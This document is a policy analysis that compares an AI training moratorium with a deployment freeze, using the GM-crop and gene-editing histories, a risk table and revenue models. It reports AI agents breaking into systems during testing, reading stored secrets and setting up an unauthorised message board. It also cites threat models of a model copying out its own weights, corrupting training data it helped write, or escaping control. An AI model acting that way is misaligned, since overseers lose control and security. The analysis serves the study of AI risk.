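After October 1998, national governments in the EU stopped approving GM crops, though no EU law ever suspended approvals. The governments had to vote on each application, and in June 1999 five of them, including France and Italy, announced that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food supply. The EU adopted those rules in 2003, and in May 2004 it approved a type of GM sweet maize for import as food.

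Farmers in Europe gained little from the restart. *Worldwide study on field trials of biotechnological crops* reports that the EU has authorised only two GM crops for cultivation since 1998, a maize, and a potato that is no longer on the market. But Europe kept importing GM crops for food and animal feed. By 2017 farmers in 24 countries were growing them on 189.8 million hectares, according to *Impacts of the EU GMO regulatory framework for plant genome editing*.

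The halt in EU approvals hurt some exporters. Grain merchants mix maize from many farms, so one unapproved variety could keep a whole shipment out of the EU. American farm groups estimated their lost maize sales at about $300 million a year, though they had an interest in a high figure. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003.

In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel found that the EU had operated a de facto moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003, and that this had caused "undue delay" in breach of the organisation's agreement on food safety and plant health. The panel did not decide whether GM crops were safe, and it did not object to the EU requiring approval before sale. Approvals had already resumed, so the ruling did not end the moratorium. The agreement doesn't cover AI, so the ruling is not a direct precedent, but it shows that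 an unofficial freeze can be easier to challenge than a strict approval law.

Research on GM crops stayed legal, but companies and universities tested far fewer of them outdoors. *The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs* reports 1,687 notifications of field trials in the EU for 1991 to 2001 (about 153 a year) and 868 for 2002 to 2018 (about 51 a year). Notifications were already declining significantly towards the end of the first period, which includes three years of the halt in market approvals.

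In a survey published in 2003 by the European Commission's research centre, 61 per cent of the private companies that replied said they had cancelled GM research in the previous four years, compared with 39 per cent of all respondents. They mainly blamed unclear rules and an uncertain market. In 2012, long after approvals had resumed, the German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to the United States and stopped developing GM crops intended only for the European market.

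There were other causes besides the lost market. Activists destroyed field trials, and a new EU directive changed the rules for them in 2001. In Italy, scientists carried out about 300 trials between 1992 and 2004 and then almost none for 20 years. *The history of GM crops in Italy* attributes this to a 2005 law that required official protocols for growing each GM species. The agriculture ministry never approved one, so scientists could not start new field trials even for basic research. Italy had in effect halted research as well as sales, so its figures can't show what a ban on sales does by itself.

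### Edited embryos and the He Jiankui case

Germline editing changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos, so a child born from them can pass the change on. Companies already sell treatments that edit a patient's other cells, whose changes are not inherited. Scientists can also edit embryos for research without starting a pregnancy. In 2016, for example, Britain's fertility regulator licensed a London laboratory to edit embryos on condition that it did not implant them.

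*Recent Developments in the Regulation of Heritable Human Genome Editing* describes a 2020 survey of 106 countries, of which 96 had laws, guidelines or other documents on the subject. None expressly permitted a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In a separate survey of 39 countries, *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* lists 25 with bans in legislation and four, including China, that relied on guidelines, which are harder to enforce.

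He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, broke the Chinese guidelines. He recruited couples in which the man had HIV and edited a gene called CCR5 in their embryos, hoping to make the children resistant to the virus. The birth of twin girls became public in November 2018, and a third child was born from another pregnancy. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison in December 2019, and China later wrote the guidelines' ban into its criminal law.

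Scientists could already lawfully edit embryos in the laboratory, and fertility clinics could implant embryos, so He Jiankui had only to combine the two in secret to produce gene-edited babies. Under a ban on release, an AI developer that has already trained its model would likewise have little left to do to break the ban. In both cases outsiders may find out only afterwards, when it can be too late to reverse what was done, as it is with a child's edited genes.

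The bar on clinical use remained in place after the breach. The summit's organisers said the risks were too great for clinical trials, but thought it was time to define a responsible path towards them. According to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, prominent scientists, including the CRISPR pioneers Feng Zhang and Emmanuelle Charpentier, went further and called for a moratorium on clinical use that would still allow research. No treaty followed, and *Evolved Eugenics and Reinforcement of “Othering”* criticises the international bar for still depending on scientists' good faith.

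### Whether halts on use dried up research

Europe offers the better evidence that a halt on use can also reduce research. Field trials fell, and companies said they had cancelled projects partly because they doubted they could sell the results. But seed companies could still sell in North and South America, so some of the work probably moved there, and the European figures overstate how much research the world lost. A worldwide ban on sales would leave companies with no other market, and might cut research much more.

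The evidence on germline editing is thinner. *Germline genome editing of human IVF embryos* argues that strict conditions for future clinical trials would stifle a young science, but that is a prediction. Counting embryo experiments would not show whether such conditions stifle research, because many countries also restrict embryo research or refuse to fund it. Some investors are willing to wait for a legal market. In 2025 Preventive, a San Francisco company, announced it had raised $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe. Scientists can also keep improving the basic tools for use in ordinary patients, where there is already a legal market.

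The two research halts lasted 7 and 38 months, less than either halt on use. Scientists who wanted to resume work helped write the new rules, and each halt had a definite task to finish. The EU's halt also ended once new rules were in place, but those rules took longer to agree on, and many Europeans still did not want the product. Four well-known cases are too few to show that research halts are generally shorter. US funding for the riskiest virus work also stopped again in 2025.

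The largest difference from AI is financial. In 1974 nobody sold a product made by gene splicing, and the 2014 pause affected 21 projects that depended on government grants. Biologists gave up time and perhaps credit for a discovery, whereas AI developers would be giving up a business they already rely on to fund new models. No single public funder could stop them by withholding grants, either. Their behaviour would probably resemble the insulin race more than the calm months before Asilomar.

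A seed company earns almost nothing from a crop it can't sell, so Europe's halt on market approvals left companies little reason to develop new crops for Europe. An AI company under a deployment freeze would have more reason to keep developing models, because it could still use them internally.

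## Which risks each measure reaches

Internal use matters to the choice between a training moratorium and a deployment freeze because a model can do harm before its release. METR argued this in January 2025, when many developers' safety policies focused on testing before public release. That was a year and a half before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. METR compared these tests to crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys, which make sense because the main danger is to the customer. A powerful AI model can also endanger people who never use it. Before release, someone can steal it, employees can misuse it, and it can pursue aims nobody intended, possibly even during training.

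METR also considers training "much less reversible" than release or internal use, because the models a developer has already trained still exist after it stops training, and someone can steal them. By contrast, customers can no longer misuse a model once the developer takes it off its public service, and the risks of internal use end when staff stop using it.

A developer could delete every copy of the weights, but it would lose a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, based on the estimate for frontier models in *AI Security Priorities* (2026). METR's comparison also assumes that release means access through a service, but publishing the weights is harder to undo than training.

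METR still wanted companies to test models before release. It also asked them to test models before wide internal use, to secure model weights before developing stronger models, and to avoid developing models that their protections could not handle. A company that followed this last recommendation would sometimes have to stop training.

### Six risks, sorted by when they begin

The table assumes a training moratorium that covers RL as well as pretraining, and a deployment freeze that covers only public release.

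| Risk | When it first arises | Under a training moratorium | Under a deployment freeze | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by outsiders | When outsiders get access | Continues with existing models | Continues with public models, but new ones stay out of reach | Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld because of its hacking ability |
| Disruption of work and institutions | When many people use a model | Continues as existing models spread | Slows, but may come in a jump afterwards | ChatGPT in Italy, where losing access changed programmers' output |
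| Theft of weights | During training, once there are weights worth stealing | Existing weights stay exposed, but no stronger ones appear | Stronger weights build up inside the company | Meta's Llama, which leaked within a week of a limited release |
| Misuse by insiders and concentrated power | When staff get access | Insiders' advantage stops growing | Insiders' advantage grows | No confirmed misuse, but Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it |
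| Unintended actions in training and tests | When a model in training or testing can use tools | Stop in training, continue in tests of existing models | Continue | OpenAI's models at Hugging Face |
| Misaligned models doing AI research | When staff use a model for research | Models can influence research but can't train a large successor | Each model can influence the next | None confirmed; *AI 2027* imagines one |

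Four of the six risks can begin before release, but the evidence for them is uneven. Models have taken unintended actions at several companies. Axios reports that models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic hacked real systems during testing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Llama is an imperfect example of theft because Meta had already given the weights to outside researchers.

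*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) analyses risk by whether a model or an employee has the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm. In these terms, neither a training moratorium nor a deployment freeze changes anyone's motives. A moratorium limits the means, because models stop getting much more capable, and a freeze limits the opportunity, but only for outsiders.

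Delaney and colleagues warn that as models improve, the case for safety most likely to fail is one that relies on a company's models being unable to do harm. A training moratorium would keep that case valid for longer, but a deployment freeze would not, because the models inside the company would keep improving.

### Harm outside the company

A training moratorium does not stop criminals from using the models they already have. Anyone with a copy of GLM-5.3, the Chinese model that Epoch AI's researchers used to attack Firefox, could keep using it. Misuse might even increase at first, since companies could still release models they had finished training and users would keep finding new uses for old ones. The moratorium limits how dangerous misuse can become in later years, which matters a lot if the next generation of models would be much more dangerous.

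A deployment freeze immediately keeps new capabilities from most criminals. But the effect probably lasts only four to seven months for any one capability unless the freeze also binds open-weight developers.

Employers and schools would keep adopting existing models under either measure. A deployment freeze would delay the extra disruption from stronger models, but a company could get around it by selling work done by an unreleased model instead of access to the model itself. Customers could then replace their own staff with that service.

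The Italian ban shows that within months programmers had come to depend on a public model for their work, but it doesn't show how much a stronger model would harm jobs or institutions.

### Theft from inside the company

A deployment freeze depends on the developer keeping its weights secure. If a thief publishes them, the freeze on that model is over. *AI Security Priorities* warns that a thief could also strip out the safeguards before passing the model on. A foreign government that stole the weights might keep them secret. The public would then see no change, but a rival state would have one of the best models in the world.

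Serving customers also creates chances for theft. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models while they run, explains that companies tend to train on uniform, tightly controlled clusters but serve customers from many kinds of machine, including rented chips and shared data centres. A model that stays inside the company may need to be kept in fewer places, so Delaney and colleagues think stealing an internal model is probably no easier than stealing a public one, and possibly harder.

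But a freeze also makes the internal model a more valuable target, and gives thieves longer to steal it before release. Suppose, with an invented figure, that the chance of a successful theft is 1 per cent a month. Over a year it is

1 − 0.99^12 ≈ 11 per cent

A training moratorium might not change the chance that someone steals a model, but a thief who succeeded in the twelfth month would get much the same model as in the first. Under a deployment freeze, the thief could get a model with another year of progress.

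The thief could also be an AI model. When OpenAI's agents broke into the company's own systems in July 2026, they read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios. Delaney and colleagues warn that a model used internally could copy its own weights out of the company. This danger remains if a developer withholds a model from customers but gives it access to sensitive systems.

### Insiders and automated research

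Staff at AI companies sometimes use versions of a model that lack the filters customers get. Developers need these "helpful-only" versions to measure what a model can do, but an employee could also use one to plan a cyberattack or make a weapon. A freeze on public release does not affect this risk.

The larger worry is a coup by whoever controls the company. Apollo Research warns that a small group, or even one person, could use internal models to stage one if the company had no internal checks on their use. A deployment freeze increases this risk because the group's models keep improving while the public's don't. A training moratorium stops the group's advantage from growing but doesn't remove it, because the company can keep any model it hasn't released when the moratorium begins to itself for the whole period. To reduce the advantage, the company would have to give others access.

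A moratorium would stop unintended actions during training only if it covered reinforcement learning, the stage in which OpenAI's agents set up an unauthorised message board. Tests of existing models would still need stricter security. OpenAI acknowledged in August that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as they become more capable.

A training moratorium interrupts the use of one model to build a stronger one, but existing models can still help prepare for later training. Delaney and colleagues describe how a misaligned model could corrupt the training data, practice tasks or tests that it helped to write. The damage could grow over time and be hard to detect. Developers might then use that material to train the first large model after the moratorium, so they would need to check any work AI did during the halt before using it.

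### Misuse or loss of control first

People often disagree about the two measures because they prioritize different risks. Those most worried about misuse have reason to prefer a deployment freeze, which limits access to new systems for people who might misuse them, while those most worried about losing control of AI have reason to prefer a training moratorium.

The evidence for misuse is more direct. Anyone can test whether a model writes working attacks, and criminals are known to want them. An expert survey also supports taking misuse seriously. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged which of 24 kinds of risk would do the most severe harm over five years. The top five were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. AI systems pursuing unintended goals did not make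 the top five, although "dangerous capabilities" may overlap with that risk.

The survey doesn't settle the choice of measure, though. A deployment freeze would help against criminals with cyberweapons and perhaps against false information, but it could make the centralisation of power worse. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from centralised power above 10 per cent even if companies and governments took cost-effective precautions. The definition of catastrophe was also fairly broad, since more than $100 billion of damage or more than a million deaths could count. Someone mainly concerned with human extinction would ask about much rarer and worse outcomes, and might look beyond five years.

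*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) rates several strategies by how much of each risk would remain. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards loss of control as the default outcome if companies build superintelligence soon. They rate a US government project that raced to build advanced AI while restricting access to it "low" for misuse but "high" for loss of control. They rate a worldwide halt to both development and deployment "low" for both. These ratings are only their judgements, and the government project differs from a deployment freeze in that it also involves an international arms race. But a freeze would share the project's main weakness, since developers would keep building stronger models privately.

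A simple calculation, again with invented numbers, shows why priorities matter so much. Let M be the expected harm from misuse and C the expected harm from loss of control. Suppose a deployment freeze prevents half of M and none of C, and a training moratorium prevents a fifth of M and half of C. The moratorium prevents more harm if

0.2M + 0.5C > 0.5M, which means C > 0.6M

Loss of control can pass this test even if it is very unlikely. A 10 per cent chance that misuse kills a million people means 100,000 expected deaths. A one-in-a-thousand chance that AI kills all eight billion people means 8 million. But if that chance is one in a million, the expected deaths fall to 8,000 and the freeze does better. Nobody can measure a probability that small for an event that has never happened, so people who accept the same arithmetic can still disagree about which measure is better.

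Richard Ngo questions the distinction between misuse and misalignment. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research at OpenAI, he argues that as AI systems become agents, misusing one will mostly mean telling it to do something on its own. The resulting behaviour may look just like that of a misaligned model. Many of the defences also overlap, such as the monitoring needed to catch malicious users and misbehaving models. Ngo prefers to talk about "misaligned coalitions", groups of people and AIs that try to seize power illegitimately, whether the people or the AIs are in charge.

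Ngo also separates small groups from large ones, which is more useful for choosing between the two measures. A terrorist group depends on a model that someone else has released, stolen or leaked, so a deployment freeze makes its task harder. A powerful company or a state may have its own model, or early access to one, so a freeze does little to stop it. Ngo points out that people who fear biological weapons from states might want more open models, because defenders could use them and the states would have AI either way.

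Company policies cover both kinds of danger. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report considered misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. The first two could lead to a catastrophe even if Anthropic never released the model.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) bases the timing of protections on a model's capabilities. At the "High" level for biology, a model could help someone with only basic training make a known biological or chemical weapon, so OpenAI must secure the weights and have safeguards against misuse before release. At the "Critical" level, a model could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process of making one without people. In effect, the framework calls for delaying release at the High level and pausing development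 at the Critical level, where theft or internal use could cause a catastrophe.

### Whether some models are too dangerous to train

If a stolen copy of a model could help someone kill millions of people, and the developer can't prevent the theft, holding back the release isn't enough. The developer would do better not to train the model.

Waiting for clear signs of danger could mean pausing too late. *Stop AI now*, a forum post, argues that a company's leaders may be unable to stop at the critical moment, perhaps because a dangerous AI has already escaped their control. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) argues for an early start using a mathematical model in which society sets a ceiling on the hazard (the risk of disaster at any given time). In the model, a pause is too late if it begins after the hazard has passed the ceiling. The pause also has to last long enough for safety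 research to protect later models, and end before the developer loses its lead over rivals.

For a single later model, the shortest pause that works is

pause = ln(h ÷ c) ÷ (m × R)

where h is the hazard from that model without a pause, c is the ceiling, m is how fast safety research lowers the hazard, and R is how much of that protection carries over to the later model. Suppose the hazard would be four times the ceiling, m is 0.2 a month, and half the protection carries over. The pause must then last ln 4 ÷ 0.1, or about 14 months. If everything carries over, seven months is enough. A developer with a six-month lead could not manage either pause alone without falling behind. The value of R is close to what Nora Belrose and her opponents were arguing about in 2023, when she doubted that research on existing models would teach people enough about stronger ones.

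The main practical objection to banning training based on forecasts is that developers can't be sure what a model will be able to do until they have trained it, so a ban would stop some harmless models and allow some dangerous ones. Whether a model counts as too dangerous also depends on its safeguards. OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity but released it with extra safeguards.

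Astra can also support the opposite conclusion, because OpenAI never completely halted the model's development. It paused only the work that fell short of its new security rules, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). This may satisfy the framework, which lets development resume once the company has specified adequate protections. But OpenAI both sets the standard and decides when it has met it, so the framework provides weak assurance that the company would ever decline to train a model.

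Developers could also decide at each stage whether to continue. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes that a single national project pause for review before pretraining, after pretraining and before internal use. The paper acknowledges that tests are unreliable and that nobody fully understands how the models work. Reviews would still give the project a chance to stop before it connected a suspicious model to the internet or trusted it with research. They would not prevent theft, because the weights of a partly trained model can also be stolen.

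Inspectors can more easily decide whether training is too dangerous by judging the developer than by judging the model, because they can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. Before training begins, they can examine a company's security, monitoring and isolation of risky work. A company that fails the inspection would have to wait, while a better-protected one might be allowed to train a similar model.

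### The case for each measure and for both

A training moratorium would roughly limit every risk in the table to what existing models can do. That makes it the better choice for someone who thinks the next generation of models could escape control, give a few people overwhelming power, or be disastrous if stolen. Even if today's models aren't very dangerous, its supporters can argue for it by showing that the next ones might be and that nobody is ready for them. The argument is weaker if making AI safe requires more capable models, or if developers can get much the same gains from methods the moratorium doesn't cover.

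The case for a deployment freeze is strongest when a finished model has a specific ability that criminals could use at once and defenders can counter. Mythos Preview fits this description well. A freeze is also easy to check from outside and quick to lift. During it, the company's researchers can study the strongest models, which a long training moratorium would prevent. All this assumes the company can be trusted to keep the model secure and use it responsibly.

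Each measure also reaches some risks that the other misses. A freeze holds back models that a company had already trained when a moratorium began, and a moratorium stops companies from training more capable models during a freeze. At least one developer has pledged to "pause development and deployment" if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes this pledge but faults it for not naming clear thresholds. Barnett and Scher want governments to build the ability to halt both activities worldwide before they need it. They admit that a halt would be hard to carry out and would delay AI's benefits, and they think it could take decades of research before development could safely resume.

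Even if training and deployment were both halted, companies could keep using the best models they already had, which the public might never have seen. Governments could reduce that advantage by limiting internal use or giving outside researchers and defenders access. The existing weights would also still need protection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some important measures, such as securing buildings and the supply of hardware, would probably take years, so a halt of a few months would end long before they were finished.

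## Revenue and computing power under each measure

Money largely determines how long a developer could keep up either halt. During a deployment freeze, the developer can continue its research but may lose the income that pays for it. A training moratorium lets it keep selling existing models but takes away much of the work it bought its chips to do.

### Where the money and chips go

AI companies pay for training with sales of released models and with money from investors and lenders. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes how better models earn more revenue and attract more investment, which pay for more computing power. Companies can use the same chips either to serve customers or to do research.

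Anthropic's finances are unusually well documented because it has filed to go public. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for July to September 2026, up from $11.6 billion the quarter before, and an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to $2 billion of non-cash charges for a donation programme and $5 billion of compute under short-term contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts its total compute and infrastructure costs that quarter at nearly $10 billion.

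OpenAI has lost far more. In 2025 it had revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, according to accounts obtained by a journalist and cited in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors). *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's sales were running at over $40 billion a year by August 2026. But the company had committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

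Epoch AI has also estimated how the two companies divided their compute spending in earlier years:

| Developer | Research and development | Serving customers | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |

These estimates are based on press reports, and Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic use projections from December 2025. Anthropic's revenue has since grown much faster than its compute spending, so a larger share of its chips may now serve customers. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* argues that, in theory, a developer should spend comparable amounts on training and serving if it can trade one for the other.

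Final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, according to one estimate. Epoch AI found that final runs were also a minority of the spending at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Chips tend to sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the calculations than of the spending.

Anthropic began publishing some figures in September. In one week of July, safety work used about 6 per cent of its research compute and AI-driven research about 12 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Those are shares of research compute only, so they don't show how much compute went to customers.

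A developer has to pay for many of its chips whether or not it uses them. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a five-year lease under which Anthropic's payments will repay investors who committed $34.5 billion to buy the chips. In all, Anthropic has committed about $895 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. It has more freedom with its short-term contracts, which made up about half of its compute spending in the third quarter.

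### One developer through a year

No developer has been through a long halt of either kind, and the government orders of 2023 and 2026 lasted four weeks or less, so this example uses an invented company. Its revenue is $60 billion a year, and it spends all of it, $50 billion on chips and $10 billion on staff and other costs. It has 100 units of chips, each costing $0.5 billion a year. It uses 40 units to serve customers and 60 for research, the same split as in the estimate for Anthropic. Without a moratorium or freeze, its sales would stay level.

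| Over one year | Revenue | Chips serving customers | Chips on research | Idle chips | Surplus or shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | $60bn | 40 | 60 | 0 | $0 |
| Training moratorium | $75bn | 60 | 30 | 10 | +$15bn |
| Freeze on new releases, all rivals bound | $60bn | 40 | 60 | 0 | $0 |
| Freeze on new releases, some rivals free | $51bn | 34 on average | 66 on average | 0 | −$9bn |
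| Withdrawal of all models | $0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | −$60bn |

The moratorium in the table stops half the company's research, including final runs, large trial runs and the production of training data. That frees 30 units. The company uses 20 of them to serve extra demand at half its usual revenue per unit, which brings in $15 billion, and leaves the other 10 idle. If it found no buyers, all 30 would be idle and it would break even. A moratorium on final runs alone would free only about six units.

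There would probably be buyers for the freed compute. In April 2026 the industry could not buy enough compute to meet demand, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), and Anthropic's costly short-term contracts suggest that the shortage continued. But if every developer switched its training chips to serving customers at once, prices would fall. A 20 per cent price cut on the company's existing sales would cost it $12 billion, most of what it had gained.

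A regulator could enforce a pause by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers, an option described in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. A milder version would reserve 70 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for safety research that companies must publish.

Under a deployment freeze, the result depends on whether customers can go elsewhere. If the freeze binds every rival, nobody can offer a newer model, so sales hold up and research continues as before. If some rivals are free to release, customers start to leave. Here sales fall each quarter by a tenth of their starting level, and the company moves the chips it no longer needs for customers into research:

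| Quarter | Revenue | Chips on research | Cost of research chips | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $15.0bn | 60 | $7.5bn | $0 |
| 2 | $13.5bn | 64 | $8.0bn | $1.5bn |
| 3 | $12.0bn | 68 | $8.5bn | $3.0bn |
| 4 | $10.5bn | 72 | $9.0bn | $4.5bn |

By the fourth quarter the company has 20 per cent more chips for research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of what extra chips are worth, in which

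software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With the same staff, 20 per cent more compute speeds up research by about 9 per cent (1.2^0.45 ≈ 1.09), a small gain for a company losing $4.5 billion a quarter. By the same formula, the training moratorium slows the remaining research on methods by about 27 per cent, so methods would improve more slowly during the halt.

### Which effect is larger

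The company can put the freed chips to use only if someone pays for them. Let D be the revenue it loses and g the share of that loss that savings or investors replace. Let k be the cost of the chips that serve customers divided by the revenue they earn. The company saves kD on serving customers but has to find (1 − g)D elsewhere in its budget, so

change in research spending = (g + k − 1) × D

Research spending grows if g is greater than 1 − k. In the example, $20 billion of chips earn $60 billion, so k is one third, and outside money has to replace more than two thirds of the lost revenue. Research spending rises by $3 billion over the year if outside money replaces all the lost revenue, and falls by $6 billion if it replaces none. With no replacement, the company has an average of 48 units for research instead of 60, and research slows by about 10 per cent.

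Anthropic could probably pay for a year-long freeze of this kind. Nolan reports that it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. With no revenue, that would cover about two years of operating expenses at the third-quarter rate, though those expenses are rising and lenders might withdraw the credit. OpenAI would depend more on investors, who might hesitate to fund a company that could not sell its newest models.

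The formula assumes that a company can give up chips it can't afford. A company with long leases may have to find another tenant, as SpaceX has done by renting capacity to Anthropic and Google. If it can't find one, it may have to cut staff or default.

A freeze would cost a growing developer more than the example suggests. Anthropic's revenue rose 47 per cent in the third quarter, and developers order chips years ahead, expecting sales to grow. Even a freeze that kept revenue level could leave a developer unable to pay for chips it had already ordered.

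If developers had to withdraw every model, a company with $60 billion to spare could put all 100 units on research, which by Tadepalli's formula would go about 26 per cent faster. A company without savings would fail, because even if it could give up every chip, it would still owe $10 billion for staff and other costs. A government that used this measure to slow research would therefore slow the poorest developers first and might speed up the richest.

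### Who gains

Developers with other income would cope best with lost sales. Google can pay for research from advertising and cloud computing, and Meta also has a large advertising business. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. It also estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which rent much of their capacity, had perhaps 20 to 30 per cent of the computing power in operation.

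Google might even gain computing capacity if a rival collapsed. It guarantees part of the rent on data centres that Fluidstack is leasing for Anthropic. At one of them, Lake Mariner, Google can take over the lease if Fluidstack stops paying.

Followers would gain on the leader under either measure. A training moratorium with a fixed ceiling stops the leader while others train up to the same level. A deployment freeze that still allows releases up to the level of the current best model lets followers match the leader's products and undercut its prices. Under the freeze, the leader keeps improving its internal models, so its technical lead may grow while its commercial lead shrinks. Price competition is already costly. Lower prices and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters.

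China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A freeze that bound only American companies would roughly double the Chinese firms' AI revenue if it moved a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's sales to them. Customers could also switch to open-weight models, which may bring their developers no income.

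An American training halt would help Chinese developers catch up in capability, but perhaps more slowly than their current lag suggests. AI Futures Project estimates that they are four to eight months behind but would need about a year to catch up, because they rely on American models and methods for much of their progress. A deployment freeze would also deprive them of new public models to copy, while American companies continued to improve their own. A government worried mainly about China's capability therefore has a reason to prefer a freeze to a moratorium, provided that nobody steals the unreleased models.

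### Incentives to cheat and reasons to agree

Under a moratorium, a developer gains most by disguising research as other work. It could stockpile training data beforehand, pay an outside firm to generate more, or later train on records of how customers use its products. The AI Futures Project would ban both buying AI-generated data and training on customers' data. As felipecalerof points out, the temptation to cheat also grows over time, because better chips and methods increase the jump in capability a developer could make by cheating.

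According to Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026), Anthropic considers compute one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Dean and Larsen propose that each company log every job on its chips, publish how it divides its compute and let outside auditors check the records. They believe strong auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all compute, the error in the example would be six units, as much as the company uses for its final training runs.

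Under a deployment freeze, a company has an incentive to sell a new model as a minor update, or to keep the model private and sell the work it does. In the example, this incentive grows from nothing in the first quarter to $4.5 billion in the fourth. Customers would notice a sudden improvement, though, so selling the model itself would be harder to hide than secret research.

On these numbers, a developer should prefer a moratorium that binds everyone to a freeze that leaves some rivals free, because the moratorium protects its sales and gives it extra chips to sell, while the freeze drives its customers away. The companies' behaviour in 2026 roughly fits this. OpenAI complained about a release delay of 13 days, while Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called in September for leading developers to slow down together. But a company gives up little by supporting a joint slowdown until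 somebody agrees to one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow frontier development on its own.

A long moratorium would be much harder for developers to accept, because their investors are paying for future models. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposed to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $62.5 billion before fees. Buyers would probably pay less if a law barred the company from training better models for several years. Many people outside the industry would also lose money, since Axios estimates that roughly 40 per cent of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI.
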